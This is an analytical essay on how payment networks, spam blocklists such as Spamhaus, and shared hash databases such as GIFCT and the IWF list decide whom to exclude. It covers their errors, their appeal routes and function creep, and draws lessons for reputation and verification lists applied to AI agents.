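Judge Richard Posner (2015), in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, described how the card companies responded to Dart's letter, which mentioned the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name a contact within a week. Mastercard stopped payments for every advert on Backpage, and Visa followed. Two days after sending the letter, Dart's office announced that his demand had compelled them to act. The adult section was only one of 11 on the site, so people advertising flats and jobs lost card payments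 too. Backpage had to make its adverts free.

Visa later swore that it had never felt threatened. But when Dart's staff offered to praise Visa at a press conference if it dropped Backpage that night, one Visa employee wrote to another that the staff's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail".

Posner explained why companies as large as Visa and Mastercard gave in to a county sheriff. Backpage's revenue was $135 million in 2014, while the two card networks had combined net revenue of more than $22 billion. Even if advertisers had paid for everything by card and the networks had kept 1 percent, they would have earned $1.35 million a year from Backpage. A criminal investigation or a scandal could have cost them far more.

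The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered Dart to stop threatening payment companies. Judge Posner wrote that the sheriff was free to criticise Backpage, but that threatening the companies with legal sanctions violated the First Amendment. The order did not require Visa or Mastercard to resume serving Backpage.

Dart's suspicions had some basis. Federal authorities seized Backpage in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution and launder money. That prosecution went through a court and targeted the people running the site. Dart's letter got a quicker result, but nobody had to prove anything first, and it hurt people selling lawful services.

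### Pornhub

Pornhub, a pornography site that let almost anyone upload videos, is the strongest case for a payment cut-off. On December 4, 2020, the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos on the site that showed the rape and abuse of children. Six days later, Mastercard and Visa blocked the use of their cards on the site. Mastercard said it had confirmed violations of its rule against unlawful content, while Visa suspended payments during its investigation.

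Within days, Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders, which made up most of its library. Victims had complained for years without getting a similar result. But performers who had verified their identity and sold lawful videos through the site also lost their income from card payments, with almost no warning.

Mastercard then wrote a more detailed rule, which took effect in October 2021. Banks that serve adult sites must certify that the sites check the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in a video, review material before publishing it and resolve complaints within seven business days. Sites had advance notice of these requirements, unlike with the sudden cut-off. The rule also raised costs for small sites that had never hosted anything illegal.

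The card networks still faced legal risk. In July 2022 a federal judge in California let a woman whose abuse had appeared on Pornhub pursue a claim that Visa had knowingly helped the site's owner make money from such videos. Visa and Mastercard then suspended payments to the owner's advertising business as well. The ruling came early in the case and did not find Visa liable, but it gave payment companies another reason to cut off doubtful customers early.

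### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout sent an open letter about games depicting rape and incest to the heads of six payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. The group had earlier campaigned against a single game, *No Mercy*, according to Bounding Into Comics' *Valve Fires Back After Mastercard Denies Role In Steam Adult Content Purge* (2025).

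Steam, the largest shop for PC games, soon banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors or their banks and networks, and removed a batch of games. The new rule singled out "certain kinds of adult content", according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*, but developers could not tell from that wording which kinds were banned.

The smaller shop itch.io went further and hid all its adult games, many of them lawful, from search while it reviewed them. It said it had acted too urgently to warn their creators. About a week later it began listing free adult games again, because nobody needed a card to get them.

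Mastercard denied responsibility, saying that it had not evaluated any game and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly. The complaints had come through banks and processors, which rejected Valve's policy of selling legal games and cited Mastercard's rule 5.12.7. That rule covers illegal sales and any sale that Mastercard thinks could damage its reputation.

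Both companies may have been telling the truth. If a network has a vague rule and fines banks for breaches, each bank has a reason to interpret the rule strictly, and so does each processor that depends on the bank. A shop may then ban lawful games that nobody at the network ever looked at, leaving the developer with no obvious person to persuade. Posner's ruling would not help the developer, because it leaves private citizens free to organise a boycott and Collective Shout is not a government body.

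### The fight over "debanking"

American politicians have taken up the complaint mainly on behalf of conservatives and industries such as firearms. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order against "politicized or unlawful debanking" (text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). The order covers refusals of service based on a customer's political or religious beliefs, or on lawful business that the provider dislikes for political reasons. Trump also told bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad, in supervising banks.

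Under a rule that took effect on June 9, 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) may no longer penalise a bank over reputation risk or press it to close accounts because of a customer's views. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), the rule puts no obligations on the banks themselves. It restrains officials who act as Sheriff Dart did, but a bank can still drop a customer on its own initiative. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026.

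In March 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe, warning that cutting customers off over their politics or religion could lead to an investigation. He cited no specific violations, according to Payments Dive. In its letter to Visa, the FTC argued that customers couldn't reasonably avoid being cut off because a few companies dominated the market, and that Visa shouldn't tolerate such cutoffs by its member banks either. Stripe replied that it did not restrict access on political grounds.

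On October 14, 2026, the OCC published a review of nine large banks. National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* (2026) reports the OCC's conclusion that banks with vague reputation policies had restricted customers because of their views or lawful business. Closure notices often explained little, and the OCC did not accept that this was because banks must keep their reports of suspicious activity secret. The OCC could not say how many customers were affected, and it did not find that any bank had broken the law.

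The same day, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced investigations but no new legal requirements, according to The Legal 500's *CFPB Announces New Initiative Targeting Debanking Practices At Large Financial Institutions* (2026). The OCC is considering further rules. Supporters of the FIRM Act, a bill against politically motivated debanking, were still urging the Senate to pass it in August 2026, according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Supporting Financial Integrity and Regulation Management (FIRM) Act*.

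These measures would probably have done little for the game developers, because the rules depend on why a company refused a customer, and a processor that drops an adult game can point to disputed payments or legal risk. The measures also come from a president with a personal stake, since Trump is suing JPMorgan Chase for $5 billion over the closure of his accounts.

### Why payment companies refuse customers

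Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say ‘no’, safely*, describes turning a customer away as a basic risk-management tool. An acquiring bank needs to be able to refuse merchants because it can end up paying their debts. Suppose a travel agency sells 400 holidays at $1,000 each and collapses before anyone leaves. If the customers dispute the charges and the agency has no money, the acquiring bank owes up to $400,000. The network also takes a risk because it generally has to make sure the other banks get paid if a member fails.

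Governments also punish payment companies for being too lenient about which customers they keep. According to the press release about Ferguson's letters, the FTC has brought numerous cases against payment firms and related companies, some for facilitating fraud.

Cut-offs have also removed illegal goods and material that other methods had failed to remove, as with Pornhub and the campaign against counterfeit software sellers. In both cases, the payment companies acted on evidence of illegal sales or content. The evidence against WikiLeaks was much weaker, and the Icelandic judges found that Valitor had none.

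### From card payments to agents

A verification intermediary paid by websites would have the same incentives that Visa and Mastercard had with Backpage, because a single agent would bring it almost no income. It would probably give in quickly to a threat from an official or a complaint from a large customer.

It could also be unclear which company was responsible for a decision, as it was with Steam. A shop might tell an agent's operator that the shop's security provider refused the agent, and the provider might say that the shop chose the rule. If several intermediaries began sharing the names of operators they had removed, one intermediary's mistake could follow an operator to the others, as a MATCH entry follows a merchant.

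Websites have more freedom than merchants, however, since a shop can overrule Cloudflare's list but can't accept Visa cards after every acquiring bank has turned it away. Intermediaries like Cloudflare also have a weaker claim to broad discretion than payment companies, because they don't have to refund a shop when an approved agent cheats it. An intermediary that promised to cover such losses would have a better reason to be selective, and new operators would probably find it harder to get approved.

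The Icelandic ruling may be of little use to an operator whose application Cloudflare rejects. DataCell won because Valitor had broken their contract, and a rejected operator may have no contract to enforce.

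## What do shared spam blocklists show about reputation lists for agents?

Many mail servers refuse mail from any sender on a shared blocklist. The best-known lists come from Spamhaus, a non-profit that claims to protect 4.5 billion users. A reputation list for agents would work similarly, with one organisation making the entries and thousands of others acting on them. Spamhaus has published blocklists since 2001, long enough to build a record of what they stop and whom they block by mistake.

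### Looking up a sender

Suppose a computer at the internet address 192.168.25.1 tries to email a company. The company's mail server reverses the address to 1.25.168.192, adds the name of a Spamhaus list, and looks up the result in the Domain Name System (DNS), which browsers use to find websites. If the sender is on the list, DNS returns a code such as 127.0.0.2, whose last number shows which list the sender is on. If not, DNS gives the same answer as for a website that doesn't exist.

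A blocklist lookup takes a few milliseconds, according to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, so a mail server can refuse a message before receiving it. The sender then gets a notice with the reason. Some of the codes Spamhaus returns are for errors, such as too many lookups from one place, and a server that treats every code as a listing can end up refusing all its mail.

The code doesn't block anything by itself, and an administrator can either reject mail from listed senders or accept it and mark it for closer filtering. But Spamhaus' *SMTP session phases*, a setup guide, recommends rejecting it, and large providers have done so. In 2018 the email blog Word to the Wise published a notice from Microsoft's mail service refusing a message because of a Spamhaus listing. Microsoft's customers had no part in that decision.

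### How addresses get on and off

Spamhaus combines its main address lists into one, called ZEN, so that a server needs only a single lookup.

| List | What it contains | Who adds entries | How an entry comes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBL (Spamhaus Block List) | Known spammers and the services that support them | Mostly human investigators | The internet provider applies and Spamhaus decides |
| CSS (Combined Spam Sources) | Addresses that have sent spam | Software | The sender uses an online form |
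| XBL (Exploits Block List) | Hijacked computers | Software | Entries expire |
| PBL (Policy Block List) | Home connections and other addresses that shouldn't send mail directly | Network owners and Spamhaus | The owner of a mail server removes its address online |

The details on getting off the CSS and XBL come from two vendors, Warmy and Egressif. Egressif says the PBL lists more than 1.4 billion addresses, about a third of all possible IPv4 addresses. Most of the people using these addresses have done nothing wrong, and Spamhaus stresses that the PBL is not a list of spammers.

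The evidence behind an entry also varies. For the XBL, software watches the mail reaching working servers and "spamtraps", addresses set up to catch spam. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to write to a spamtrap, so a message to one is strong evidence of spam. The SBL depends more on judgement. Its grounds for listing include hosting phishing pages and trying to crack passwords, but also selling software that harvests email addresses and providing "bulletproof hosting", which means declining to disconnect customers who commit abuse.

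Only the internet provider in charge of an address, not the person using it, can ask Spamhaus to remove it from the SBL. The provider must explain how it solved the problem. Removal is free, and Spamhaus alone decides. Warmy says that senders can take a contested SBL listing to a "European Review Team". By contrast, Spamhaus says that removing a single mail server from the PBL takes about 15 minutes and lasts a year.

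Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in London in 1998, and it is now based in Andorra. A partner company, Spamhaus Technology, distributes the data and sells it to heavy users, but Spamhaus itself, a non-profit, controls the entries. Spamhaus doesn't name any outside body that can overrule it.

### What the lists catch

*Spamhaus ZEN* (DNSBL Resource, 2007) measured how much spam each list caught. The SBL alone caught very little, the XBL about half, the PBL often more than 60 percent, and ZEN as a whole regularly more than 80 percent. These figures are old, come from one reviewer, and don't measure how much legitimate mail was lost, though the reviewer called ZEN very accurate.

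The biggest disputes have been about the SBL, which investigators compile by hand and sometimes use to put pressure on companies, but that list added little to the filtering. Most of the filtering came from lists that record what an address did or what kind of connection it is. An agent reputation list could likewise record attacks without trying to punish operators for their policies.

### Suing Spamhaus

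The best-known legal challenge to a listing came from e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Chicago. It sued in 2006, claiming that Spamhaus had damaged its business and defamed it. Spamhaus, then a British organisation, first answered the suit, then withdrew its answer and let e360 win by default. The judge awarded $11,715,000 and barred Spamhaus from listing the company.

That figure came from David Linhardt, who ran e360. Justia's *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The* shows he claimed $9,250,000 for lost work with prospective customers and $2,465,000 for other losses, and nobody challenged him. In 2007 an appeals court upheld the default judgment but threw out the damages and the ban. Linhardt's statement alone did not prove the losses with enough certainty, according to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007).

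The lower court then awarded e360 $27,002. It had limited what the company could claim because e360 repeatedly failed to turn up for questioning and gave unresponsive answers, according to ISBA's *E360 Insight, Inc. v. The Spamhaus Project* (2011). Both sides appealed, and in September 2011 the appeals court cut the award to $3 (Hamilton, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, 2011).

The case is weak evidence that the listing was right, because Spamhaus had defaulted and the courts never had to decide whether e360 sent spam. It is better evidence that suing is a poor way to correct a blocklist. The case took five years, and e360 had gone out of business before it ended. The ruling was also hard to enforce against a foreign organisation. In October 2006 the judge refused e360's request to hold Spamhaus in contempt for disobeying the ban.

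### Listing a registry to move its policy

If a provider won't disconnect an abusive customer, Spamhaus may also list other addresses belonging to the provider or to the company that connects it to the internet, which Spamhaus calls escalation. This blocks mail from people who had nothing to do with the abuse, and their complaints put pressure on the provider.

In 2007 a gang known as Rock Phish was registering Austrian domain names for fake bank pages. It had used Hong Kong names until the registry there started to clean up. The researcher Gary Warner counted 69 Austrian domains in about two months, according to The Register's *Austrian domain registrar 'aids' phishers* (2007). He told nic.at, the Austrian registry, that the owners' details were false and that the gang had paid with stolen cards. Nic.at wanted proof and suggested sending registered letters, at his expense, to show that they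 were undeliverable.

Nic.at thought it had no right to do more. In *"Phishing Domains" and nic.at*, a presentation of the registry's side, Richard Wein argued that the harm came from the websites, not the domain names. Austria's Supreme Court had ruled that nic.at was not responsible for content, and the registry didn't want to become an "Internet Police". Spamhaus answered that other registries removed phishing domains as a priority.

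On June 13 Spamhaus listed 256 addresses belonging to the domain registry nic.at for "spam support", as a copy of the entry posted by Florian (2007) shows. Most of the registry's emails to domain owners and registrars stopped getting through. After a lawyer intervened, Spamhaus removed the working addresses and left a symbolic entry that blocked nothing.

The two sides disagree about what this achieved. Spamhaus' *Ongoing abuse problems at Nic.at and DENIC* (2015) claims nic.at reported suspending the domains on the day of the listing, and that the gang soon left Austria and faded away. Wein says the registry refused to withdraw the domains, and that its board later decided only to pass on complaints, share owners' details with people reporting abuse, and open an abuse mailbox. The Register found that some of the domains had gone offline, but could not tell who was responsible.

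The registry kept its basic policy. Spamhaus named 42 abusive Austrian domains that appeared between November 2014 and August 2015, and Nic.at again replied that it needed a court order. Spamhaus objected that researchers can recognise a malicious domain in minutes, while proving that its owner's details are false can take longer than the criminals need the domain. Both positions had some merit. Spamhaus could use its blocklist to punish the registry within a day, but that couldn't resolve a disagreement about what Austrian law allowed.

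### The wrong network in Latvia

Three years later Spamhaus was trying to shut down computers that it believed were controlling a botnet. The computers belonged to a customer of Microlines, a small Latvian internet provider that reached the wider internet through a larger one, LATNET Serviss. Spamhaus tried to pressure LATNET Serviss but listed the wrong addresses. Those addresses belonged to a mail system at the University of Latvia, which handled abuse complaints for LATNET Serviss under a contract. Universities, government bodies and the registry for Latvian domains used the mail system.

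In the report it published through NIC.LV, the registry's security team traces the error to a shared email address. Spamhaus saw that complaints about LATNET Serviss went to an address at latnet.lv and assumed that the company owned the domain. The team explained the mistake on June 4, and Spamhaus removed the entry that afternoon. On July 13 Spamhaus listed the same mail system again, this time with 256 addresses, and took almost 11 hours to correct the same mistake.

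A day later Spamhaus listed LATNET Serviss itself and told it to cut off the whole Microlines network, though the complaint concerned two of the network's 8,192 addresses. LATNET Serviss agreed to block those two addresses but refused to disconnect innocent customers. When it pointed out that it was one of Latvia's biggest providers, Spamhaus replied that Latvia was "one of the smallest nations in the world".

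Spamhaus had some grounds for frustration. It had sent abuse reports for months without an answer, according to Help Net Security's *Spamhaus disputes with Latvia's top-level domain registry over blocked IP ranges*. Linford called the security team "cluelessly negligent", and the team admits it never replied to several automated notices. Softpedia's *Trend Micro Defends Spamhaus Assessment in Latvian Blacklist Controversy* reports that a researcher at a security company backed Spamhaus's view of Microlines, and attributes the mix-up to outdated public records.

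Spamhaus could have been right about the botnet and still have listed the wrong party. When LATNET Serviss asked where it could appeal, the security team acknowledged that there was nowhere to do so and called for an independent adjudicator.

Other providers gave in to Spamhaus without being convinced. In January 2011 Jeffrey Lyon of the hosting company Black Lotus told a network operators' mailing list that he had blocked customers "without any form of due process or evidence" from Spamhaus (Lyon 2011). He was writing in anger and gave only his side. Later that year Spamhaus listed some addresses of the Dutch provider A2B because of its customer Cyberbunker, a host that ignored complaints about spam and phishing. The Register's *Spamhaus and ISP spar over 'email DoS' blacklisting* (2011) reports that Spamhaus had been notifying A2B since June and escalated the listing in October, so A2B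 had months of warning, unlike the university in Latvia.

### Many people behind one address

Even an accurate listing can block the wrong person, because people share internet addresses. A home connection may get a new address, and its old one may go to another customer. Many internet providers also put several households behind a single address. Spamhaus warns websites not to use the XBL to refuse visitors, because the person they turn away is probably not the one with the hijacked computer.

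Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues measured the problem in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020). They searched BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, for addresses that several users shared at once, and used connection logs from a global network of test devices to find addresses that providers reassign. They checked 151 public blocklists for both kinds of address. Between 53 and 60 percent of the lists included reused addresses, with roughly 30,000 to 45,000 such entries. A single entry could affect as many as 78 legitimate users and last as long as 44 days. The user count is probably too low, because the search detected only BitTorrent users.

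The study estimates how many people a blocklist could affect, not how many lost access, which depends on which websites and mail servers use each list. Cloudflare came closer to measuring the effect in *One IP address, many users* (2025). It found that its customers' traffic limits hit addresses shared by many households about three times as often as other addresses, although the shared addresses were no more likely to send automated traffic.

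Agents could make this worse. According to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), traffic from AI platforms comes from a small range of addresses and their agents run on the same software and hardware, which makes it harder to block one abuser without blocking the whole platform.

### When half the listings are wrong

Abusive agents may be a small minority, which would make even a good detector unreliable. Suppose a list covers 100,000 agents, 1 percent of them abusive, and the detector catches 95 percent of the abusive agents but wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. It would flag 950 abusive agents and 990 innocent ones.

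- Of the 1,000 abusive agents, it lists 950.
- Of the 99,000 innocent agents, it lists 990.

Only 49 percent of the 1,940 agents on the list are abusive. The detector is right about 99 percent of all agents, but there are 99 innocent agents for every abusive one, so wrongly flagging a small share of the innocent agents adds about as many listings as correctly flagging most of the abusive ones.

| Case | Correct listings | Wrong listings | Share correct |
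|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| Detector catches every abusive agent | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent agents | 950 | 99 | 91% |
| 10 percent of agents are abusive | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| A second, independent check with the same error rates | 903 | 10 | 99% |

Reducing false alarms changes the result far more than catching more abusers, which barely affects it. A second check would help most, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, both might flag a busy fare-comparison agent as an attacker. A person could review the doubtful cases, but 1,940 reviews at 15 minutes each would take 485 hours, or about 12 working weeks.

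Better evidence would reduce the need for review. The closest equivalent to a spamtrap for agents might be a login page for accounts that never existed, since an honest agent has no reason to try a password there. It would catch agents guessing passwords, but not those placing fraudulent orders that look normal.

The list also needs a way to remove the 990 innocent agents. Otherwise, wrong entries will accumulate if the detector makes new mistakes each month. The XBL limits this by letting entries expire. With the same rule, a persistent abuser would soon be listed again, while a wrongly listed agent would be removed after a few days without having to appeal.

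### One entry for a whole operator

The example assumes that each entry covers one agent with one user. Now suppose the same 100,000 agents belong to 100 operators, each with 10 abusive users and 990 innocent ones. If the list names operators, each entry blocks 990 innocent users, even if the detector never makes a mistake. A list of every operator with a proven case of abuse would include all 100.

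Listing an operator makes more sense if abusers are concentrated there. If 500 of the 1,000 abusers used a single careless operator, listing it would remove half of all abuse but also block 500 innocent users. The list's owner would therefore have to look at the share of an operator's users who are abusive, not just the number of complaints. An operator with a million users, 0.1 percent of them abusive, has 1,000 abusers and would attract more complaints than the careless one, though it may be much better run.

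The threat of a listing might also lead an operator to remove abusers itself, as escalation was meant to do in Austria and Latvia. This works best when the operator can identify the abusers and act against them, and when the list's owner doesn't demand far more than the evidence supports, as Spamhaus did when it wanted 8,192 addresses cut off because of two. Where a website can tell users apart, blocking individual users would avoid much of this harm.

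Cloudflare can now revoke verified status for everything an organisation runs. This resembles escalation but has a narrower reach, because the agents affected belong to the organisation that broke the rules. Spamhaus's listing in Latvia hit a university that had only answered another company's complaints.

### Lists that agents already face

Spamhaus's own lists can already affect agents, because websites can check visitors against them. A free web server add-on, mod_spamhaus, does this with the SBL. By default, it lets listed visitors read pages but not submit anything, such as a comment. Spamhaus also advises websites to let blocked users find out why they were blocked. A reputation list for agents could copy both ideas, so that a wrongly listed agent could still look up opening hours while its operator sorts out the problem.

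These lists work on addresses, though, and an agent can run on a rented server one day and its user's laptop the next. A list could instead identify an agent by its key or its operator's domain, but both are easy to replace. Listing the company behind the agent would be harder to evade, but it requires knowing which company that is, and a mistake would do more harm to an innocent company with many agents.

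Cloudflare's verified directory, the main public list of agents, avoids the problem by listing the agents to admit. An operator that loses its place can't get back in with a new key and has to satisfy Cloudflare's policy again.

Email has shared allowlists too. DNSWL, one of them, states in its *Policy* that nobody has a right to be on the list and that its editors add or remove entries at their sole discretion. Spamhaus claims the same freedom over removals from its blocklist. But when a sender appears on neither list, the receiving server can usually still judge the message by its contents. A shop that admits only verified agents turns unknown ones away without any such check, so even an allowlist with no wrongful removals would shut out honest agents whose operators had never heard of it.

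## Do shared safety lists stay within their original purpose?

Spamhaus built its lists to stop spam, but it also used one to press an Austrian registry to change its policy. This is function creep, the use of a tool for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Similarly, companies adopted lists of forbidden images to fight child sexual abuse, and the technology was later used against terrorism too. Britain's child-abuse filter now also blocks sites selling fake watches.

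### Sharing a hash instead of a picture

Possessing a child-abuse image is a crime in most countries, so companies that want to keep one from reappearing on each other's sites share hashes instead of copies. A hash is a code calculated from the image. Cryptographic hashing finds only exact copies, since changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Perceptual hashing gives similar codes to pictures that look similar. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body with a shared database of terrorist content, uses both kinds, according to its website.

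Its main method for images is PDQ, which Facebook developed and GIFCT (2021) describes. A program converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to a standard size. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. The result is a hash of 256 bits, each a 0 or a 1. Re-saving a picture mostly changes the fine detail, so most of the bits stay the same.

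A computer compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their hashes differ, called the Hamming distance. Unrelated pictures should differ in about half of their 256 bits, a distance of around 128, while a re-saved copy might have a distance of 10. A platform that treats any distance up to 30 as a match would catch the copy and very few unrelated pictures. A higher limit would catch more heavily edited copies but also more innocent pictures.

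Suppose YouTube removes an execution video and adds its hash to the database. When someone uploads a copy to Dropbox, Dropbox calculates the copy's hash, finds the match and can check the video against its own rules. Neither company sends the other a video or any user data. The match shows only that the two files look alike, and the copy could be part of a news report.

Hashes also make a list hard to inspect. GIFCT (2025) says it is extremely difficult to recreate the original material from a hash. An outsider who obtained the whole database could check pictures they already had against it, but would otherwise see only millions of numbers.

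### From child abuse to terrorism

*The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) traces how this kind of cooperation spread. Hany Farid and Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash for finding child-abuse images, in 2009. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. The non-profits National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain maintain databases of hashes that companies can use to block copies of these images.

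When others proposed a similar database for terrorism, social media companies hesitated. Executives worried that terrorism was much harder to define than child abuse, and that some governments use the word for their opponents. One predicted that once governments heard about the database, "they would all come knocking".

The companies changed their minds later in 2016. After attacks in Paris and Brussels, EU legislators had demanded action and threatened to pass laws if companies did not act voluntarily. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the database that December and founded GIFCT the next year.

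The member companies of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) avoided defining terrorism by limiting their shared list to images and videos from organisations on a UN sanctions list, such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In March 2019, a gunman who belonged to none of these groups livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT made an exception for his footage and then wrote a protocol for similar attacks, the first of several changes to the criteria.

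| Date | What members could add | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Images and videos from groups on the UN list | Pressure to act against Islamic State and similar groups |
| 2019 | Attackers' own footage of murders or attempted murders | The Christchurch attack |
| 2021 onwards | Attackers' manifestos, terrorist groups' branded publications and links to terrorist material | The UN list left out most far-right violence |

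There were good reasons for the 2021 change. The man who killed 23 people in El Paso had cited the Christchurch gunman's manifesto as an inspiration, but members could not share the manifesto's hash. Many of the people GIFCT consulted thought the narrow scope was biased, because nearly all the entries came from Islamist groups. GIFCT also planned to use lists from the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five governments, and to cover groups such as the Proud Boys, according to *Tech giants to target attacker manifestos, far-right groups*, a Reuters report in the Otago Daily Times.

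The 2021 change has added little so far. At the end of 2025 the database had about 408,000 distinct items, of which 329,000 were images, 79,000 videos and only about 200 texts, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). It had 2.4 million hashes, or about six per item, because edited copies of the same video can have different hashes. Attackers' footage accounted for about 13 percent of the hashes.

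The protocol for attackers' footage also covers "mass violence", whether or not the attacker had a political aim. GIFCT has used it for shootings at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, and a high school in Perry, Iowa. These incidents stretched the category but changed the database little, adding 3 and 41 hashes respectively.

A bigger change may be coming, because in 2026 GIFCT planned to discuss audio, sharing links and "user journey mapping" with its members. If user journey mapping means following people as they move between platforms, GIFCT would be sharing information about people as well as files.

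### Who checks the database

GIFCT grew from 4 members in 2017 to 39 at the end of 2025. TikTok, GitHub and the AI company Anthropic joined in 2025. X, formerly Twitter, left to focus on its own safety work. The report lists 23 companies and services that use the database or are connecting to it.

Douek calls arrangements like this "content cartels", in which platforms cooperate to remove content or users without adequate oversight. She thinks cooperation can be useful, since people removed from one platform often move to another. But she objects that when companies present a united front, they face less public pressure without becoming more accountable. She also expects the model to spread. By 2020 politicians and researchers were proposing similar cooperation against election interference, deepfakes and hate speech, often citing the child-abuse databases as a precedent.

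GIFCT replies that adding a hash does not remove anything from another member's platform, and that each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match. This argument is more convincing for YouTube than for a small company. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, has pointed out that small companies can't afford the thousands of moderators that Facebook employs. Without them, a small company is more likely to accept another member's judgement.

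Members can tell each other whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2 percent of hashes had feedback at the end of 2025, the same share as a year earlier. Most of it was positive. The other 98 percent may have no feedback because members agreed with the entries or because nobody looked at them. About three-quarters of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour are listed for glorifying terrorism, which is harder to judge than a threat or a filmed murder.

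GIFCT has made several reforms. It commissioned an independent assessment of its effects on human rights (GIFCT, 2021), and later reported that it had adopted a human rights policy and moved management of the database to its own staff (GIFCT, 2022). In 2024, researchers at START, an American terrorism research centre, led a review of the database with member companies and experts from government and civil society. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold permanent seats on the board, and the other members elected Discord and Twitch to join them for 2026.

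Outsiders still can't check the entries, since only GIFCT and members that have signed an agreement can use the database. A committee of academics, governments and civil society groups gives advice but does not decide what goes in.

Reviewing all 408,000 items at a minute each would take one person 6,800 hours, more than three years of full-time work. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 would take about 17 hours and show the share of wrong entries to within about three percentage points. But members delete some of the original files to comply with privacy laws, so an auditor could check only entries whose originals somebody had kept.

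### Britain's child-abuse filter

In 2004 the British internet provider BT introduced a filter, called Cleanfeed, to block web pages on an IWF list. Other providers built similar systems. Checking every page customers opened would have been expensive, so the filter worked in two stages. It first picked out requests to servers that held a listed page, then sent only those requests through a machine that checked the full address.

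In December 2008 the IWF listed a Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions whose cover showed a naked girl. The filters then sent all visits to Wikipedia through a few machines, so thousands of British users appeared to share a handful of internet addresses. Wikipedia could not tell vandals from other visitors, and Douek notes that most British users could no longer edit any article. The IWF removed the article from its list within days. Wikipedia's editors noticed the problem quickly, but a small site might not have, because some providers showed visitors an ordinary error page.

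The filter's purpose changed in 2011. Film studios had won a case against Newzbin, a site that helped its members find pirated films, but a successor called Newzbin2 soon appeared abroad. The studios asked the High Court to make BT block it. Mr Justice Arnold agreed, partly because BT already had suitable equipment. BT accepted that the block was technically feasible and did not argue that it would cost too much. Later orders covered other providers and other piracy sites.

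In 2014 Cartier and other luxury brands asked the same judge to block sites selling counterfeits. Parliament had given courts a specific power to order blocks for copyright infringement but not for trademark infringement. The judge decided his general power to issue injunctions was enough, so a filter introduced about ten years earlier for child-abuse images was now also used to protect luxury brands. The Court of Appeal agreed with him in 2016.

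The courts did limit use of the tool. Each order named particular sites after a public hearing, and in the Cartier judgment the court let affected internet users ask for an order to be changed and favoured giving orders an end date. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that trademark owners must pay the providers' costs of carrying out the orders, which made new requests less attractive.

The IWF's own list did not expand to cover piracy or counterfeits. The courts reused the providers' equipment and left the list alone.

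### Lists and plans that did not expand

The IWF's list has kept to its purpose largely because the law defines what belongs on it. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes how staff check whether each report, web address, image and video meets the threshold for criminal classification. A person grades every image or video and a separate team reviews the grades, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. Staff assessed 514,831 images and videos of child sexual abuse this way in 2025. The IWF keeps its list secret because publishing it would help people find the material, but it has let outsiders examine its work, including Ken Macdonald, a former director of public prosecutions, who did a human rights audit in 2013.

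Apple never launched the photo-checking system it announced in August 2021. iPhones would have compared photos with a list of hashes of child-abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Critics objected mainly that the system could search for anything whose hash was on the list. A government might order Apple to add images of a banned protest, and the phone's owner would not be able to tell. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan.

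Apple promised to refuse such demands. As safeguards, it planned to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries, and to have a person review an account only after about 30 matches. It also planned to publish a code that would let people check that every phone had the same list. None of this made it harder for a government to order Apple to reuse the system.

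Apple postponed the launch within a month and abandoned the plan in December 2022. The following year Erik Neuenschwander, who was in charge of user privacy at Apple, said the risk of expansion was one of the reasons. Because the system never launched, the case doesn't show whether governments would have made such demands.

### What made expansion more likely

Four conditions seem to affect whether a shared safety list stays within its original purpose: a vague category, secrecy about the entries, a lack of outside checks, and equipment that is easy to reuse.

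| Case | Vague category | Secret entries | Little outside checking | Cheap to reuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWF list | No | Yes | No | Yes | Stayed with child abuse |
| British filter | No | In part | No, for court orders | Yes | Expanded to piracy and counterfeits |
| GIFCT database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Criteria widened several times |
| Apple's plan | No | Yes | In part | Yes | Abandoned before launch |

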